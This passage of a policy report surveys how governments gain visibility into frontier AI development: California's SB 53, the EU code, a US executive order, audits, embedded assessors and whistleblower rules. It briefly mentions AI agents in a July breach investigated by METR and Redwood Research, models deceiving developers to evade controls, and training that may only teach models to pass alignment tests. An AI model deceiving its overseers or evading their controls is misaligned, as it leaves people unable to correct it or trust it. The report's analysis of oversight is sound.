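| US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary framework, complete but unpublished | None | Government access for up to 30 days before release | None |

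The European rules cover the most models and risks. Their strictest duties start at 10^25 training calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the EU's AI Office can add smaller models it considers dangerous. The rules also cover risks that the state laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation. The AI Act sets broad requirements, and a voluntary code of practice supplies the detail.

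KPMG (2026) suggests that the three US state laws may come to work as a national standard. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common rules wherever they operate. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed this outcome and calls it "reverse federalism".

### Published frameworks

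SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, which developers used to write voluntarily. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Its framework must explain how it sets capability thresholds, protects its models' weights, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of internal use. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card.

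The public can hold developers to their commitments because the law requires developers to follow their own frameworks and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, supports compulsory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

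But each company still decides what its framework contains. SB 53 would allow a change like Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause, provided the company published its reasons. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, so embarrassment may deter companies more than the fine.

Developers may also remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A later investigation could compare the two versions, but the public can't check the company's description.

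### Confidential reports

Some of what a government needs to know would help attackers or competitors if it became public. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. To keep these summaries confidential, the law requires the office to limit access to staff who need the information and exempts the summaries from the state's public records law.

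Developers have to send these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. That may be too slow, because a model could go from first use to release between two reports. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview six weeks after wide internal use began. The summaries also contain only what the developer's own assessment found, and the state has no independent way to discover what that assessment missed.

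Developers have also reported confidentially to the government outside this system. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They informed the US government before the public, according to the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks, urged the operators of those networks to switch to newer encryption faster, The Record reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). The companies announced the weaknesses publicly three days later but withheld their methods.

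Governments thus had time to act, and attackers did not learn how to exploit the weaknesses. But outsiders cannot judge the danger for themselves and have to rely on official assurances. For example, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House's view that the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat".

### Testing before release

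A government that tests a model itself does not have to rely on the developer's summary. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary process for this (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026). The director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. After that, the model goes first to "trusted partners" selected in collaboration with the government. The order rules out using any of its provisions to create a compulsory licence.

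The results may never become public, because neither side has to publish them or even disclose that a review took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive". The White House finished the framework itself by the beginning of August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

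The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's civilian body for testing AI, also has agreements to examine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The policy consultant Michelle De Mooy writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

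Britain's AISI also depends on developers' cooperation but has published much more, including its findings on Mythos Preview. Secret tests can inform the government's own decisions, but organizations such as hospitals need to know about a danger to prepare for it.

Thirty days before release is also late for a government to get access to a model. If the government had received Mythos Preview 30 days before its announcement, Anthropic's staff would already have been using it widely for 12 days.

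### Incident reports

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The report includes the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The public can also report incidents.

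Much depends on what counts as an incident. The definition covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if it leads to death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property in a single incident;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

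The July breach at Hugging Face caused no reported injuries, so it could probably count only under the deception clause. OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether it did. The EU's code fits such a case better because it has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which developers must report within five days. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. No federal law requires US developers to report events like the July breach. In a New York Times report that The Indian Express republished, Representative Suhas Subramanyam said he could not be sure the incident was unprecedented, because reporting was still voluntary.

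Narrow definitions leave out most near misses, which could help estimate risk when base rates are missing. Suppose developers log 50 near misses of one kind each year, and investigators judge that one in 500 such events would turn into a disaster. That suggests about one disaster every ten years. The one-in-500 figure is uncertain, but a few years without a disaster would be far weaker evidence about the risk. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log near misses systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

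California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. A company that monitors its models poorly may therefore report an incident late, or never report it, without missing the deadline.

### Audits

In an audit, an independent organisation checks a company's claims against its records. California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York's legislators also dropped an audit requirement after fierce opposition. Illinois kept its requirement in SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The first audits are not due until 2028.

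The largest US companies have voluntarily promised audits. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Each company is to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor and have a committee of its board review the findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). CNA reports that in early December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027.

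The accord contains no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it also does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. An auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, and without a common standard, outsiders can hardly tell whether it was lenient.

California has begun to address this problem with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who sponsored AB 1405, objects to letting the industry "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

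Compulsory outside evaluation has been just as contentious in Europe. The AI Act lets developers evaluate their own models. The code of practice requires outside evaluators unless a company's model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company cannot find qualified experts. The second exception is broad because the field has few experts.

### Whether evidence should come before verification

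Audits work best when a company has made precise claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who took part in the Hugging Face investigation, argues that AI companies have not yet made such claims about the risk that humans lose control of AI. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a more powerful system would try to escape human control. In her view, an auditor trying to verify a company's safety claims will find them too vague to confirm or disprove.

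Cotra therefore wants developers and outside investigators to produce much more evidence first, and to publish as much of it as they can. Investigators would work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for ways to test them, and explaining their methods and data so that readers could reach their own conclusions.

She expects three benefits. Companies could copy each other's safety methods, which is hard now because there are legal and social obstacles to competitors sharing details in private. Scientists outside the industry could influence the standards; they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less than company employees from faster progress. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

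Cotra concedes that investigators can't publish everything. METR explained its methods in the Hugging Face report but did not release its code or the prompts it gave its own AI tools. As a METR researcher, Cotra has a professional interest in a larger role for outside investigators, although her proposal would also make METR's work easier to criticise.

Her argument is strong for loss of control, where researchers still disagree about what to measure. It is weaker for hacking and biological weapons, because detailed evidence of what a model can do may also be a guide to doing it. Governments also don't need to wait for a mature science to check some narrow claims. An auditor can already verify, for example, whether a company monitors every training run or ran all the tests its framework promises.

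### Embedded assessors

Outside evaluators usually test a model through the same kind of connection that customers use. OpenAI says it has allowed independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but such tests reveal little about how a company uses and monitors its models internally.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving independent evaluators the kind of access an employee has to a developer's systems, staff and documents. The evaluators would start by assessing how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and how well the models are aligned. They would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have a clear way to escalate urgent concerns. Chief executives of frontier companies have committed to hosting such assessments. METR had eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's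 internal data, which shows that a developer can give outsiders information that no public document contains.

The terms of access largely determine what assessors can find, as OpenAI's handling of the July incident shows. It let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigate, but only on conditions that The Indian Express describes:

- The researchers could study the agents' records only at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first invited them for two days and then asked them back twice, for a total of six days on site.
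- They could examine only part of the activity during a single week, although the whole episode lasted two months.
- OpenAI eventually shared more than 1,000 very long transcripts, far too many to read in the time, so the researchers used AI models to analyse them. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, found these models too ready to believe the agents' reasoning.

Cotra said the team's view of the incident changed a lot over the six days, and that they learned some of the most important facts only on the last day. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, thought the investigation had arguably missed the most important part. OpenAI's own report covered the full two months, but in less depth.

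OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported publication of their findings, and that it would use the experience to improve future investigations. No law required it to do so. METR's 91-page report became the most detailed public account of the incident. But the researchers could investigate only by invitation, and they acknowledged in a footnote that their work depends on good relationships with companies. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit, contrasts this with nuclear power and aviation, where outside safety experts get access even though companies also have secrets to protect.

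Embedded assessors also need to know whom to tell when they find something urgent. If they can report only to the company, the government may not learn of a danger until months later, from a published report with passages removed.

### Whistleblowers

Employees often learn about a problem before an auditor finds it or it appears in a report. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for disclosing a problem, or from making them sign contracts that prevent disclosure. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also let employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and a court can make the company pay the legal fees.

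The whistleblower protection in SB 53 is limited. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The law protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, but not to outside evaluators such as METR. One of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October wrote that the company gave his communication with METR as the reason. An employee in a similar position could not count on this part of SB 53.

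New York's legislators removed whistleblower protection from the RAISE Act. CSIS calls this a missed opportunity because such protection is cheap and widely considered effective. European employees have stronger rights under the EU's general whistleblowing directive.

Even with a good whistleblower law, a report depends on an insider noticing a problem, recognising that it is serious and being willing to risk their career. Governments cannot count on such reports, but the possibility of one makes it riskier for a company to conceal what it knows.

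### Proposals in Congress

Congress had not passed a comparable federal law by early December 2026. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

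Supporters of the bill disagree about whether states should be able to set stronger rules. The original text would bar states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would let stronger state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

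Doug Fiefia, a Utah state legislator, objects to a provision that would hold back state AI regulation for three years. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him as saying at a debate, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 200-fold in three years.

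Several other proposals would help the government see into AI development. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent assessment. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have a federal standards agency lead model testing, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to inform congressional leaders about serious incidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would go much further by pausing advanced AI development until a new agency exists.

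Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, while Trump remains president. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring see bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models but think the scope and timing of any law are uncertain.

### Objections to visibility

Critics of the federal process fear that voluntary testing will in practice become a licence. De Mooy writes that the process operated informally while officials were drafting the framework, and that companies probably felt they had too much to lose by resisting government pressure. During that period, OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks before releasing it more widely, and the June export-control order made Anthropic's best models unavailable. Levi and colleagues warn that companies that stay out of the process may be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts.

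De Mooy still thinks reviewing models before release is reasonable in principle. She wants published criteria for which models are covered, a time limit on each review, and permission to release the model when time runs out unless the government invokes a specific legal power. Developers would receive written reasons and could appeal. Reporting duties are less of a problem because a company can release a model without waiting for an answer.

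Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. About 100 organisations have early access to restricted models under the federal process, but the government has not published how it selects them. A politically connected company could gain months of protection, or a commercial lead, over its rivals. De Mooy points to export controls on encryption as a better precedent. The government published the key lengths that triggered a review but kept its assessment methods classified. A similar threshold for AI would be harder to write, since training compute is a poor measure of danger and developers could design their models to score just below a published capability limit.

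Each additional person who knows a secret might leak it, and a government database of dangerous capabilities would attract spies and thieves. California reduces this risk by collecting summaries and not requiring developers to hand over model weights. Embedded assessors can reduce it further by leaving all the sensitive material on the company's premises. OpenAI did this in the Hugging Face investigation, but the restriction also limited how much the investigators could read, which made the investigation less thorough.

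A different worry is that the largest companies will write the rules to suit themselves. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter commentary, notes that the signatories of the September accord already have safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If Congress turned the accord into law, smaller rivals would have to pay to set these up.

Revenue thresholds partly address this objection. Developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from most of SB 53's duties, and those that train smaller models are exempt from all of them. But these exemptions leave the state with less information about smaller developers, and California's legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller companies, or companies behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too. State officials also have little practical power over developers abroad, including the Chinese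 companies that make many of the best open models.

Governments may lack the expertise to understand the information they receive. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and AI companies can pay specialists far more than a state can. Singer and colleagues, in their Carnegie study of SB 53, conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate. The state and AI companies compete for the same experts. One contributor to the study now works for the Office of Emergency Services, but another has joined Anthropic and a third OpenAI. AISI's work on Mythos Preview shows that a government can build a capable testing team if it decides to. Where a government has not built one, publishing more evidence would let outside scientists do some of the analysis.

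Industry groups also object to the cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the association expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. Legislators passed 131 of these in 2025, and most have nothing to do with reporting by frontier developers.

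The association's chief executive, Matt Schruers, has a better argument, warning that conflicting state requirements are especially expensive for small businesses. But the three frontier laws have nearly identical definitions and exempt small businesses from most or all of their duties. A large developer can prepare one framework and one set of test summaries for all three states, and it already produces most of this material for its system cards. Audits and embedded assessors will take more staff time and money, and nobody has yet published a reliable estimate of how much.
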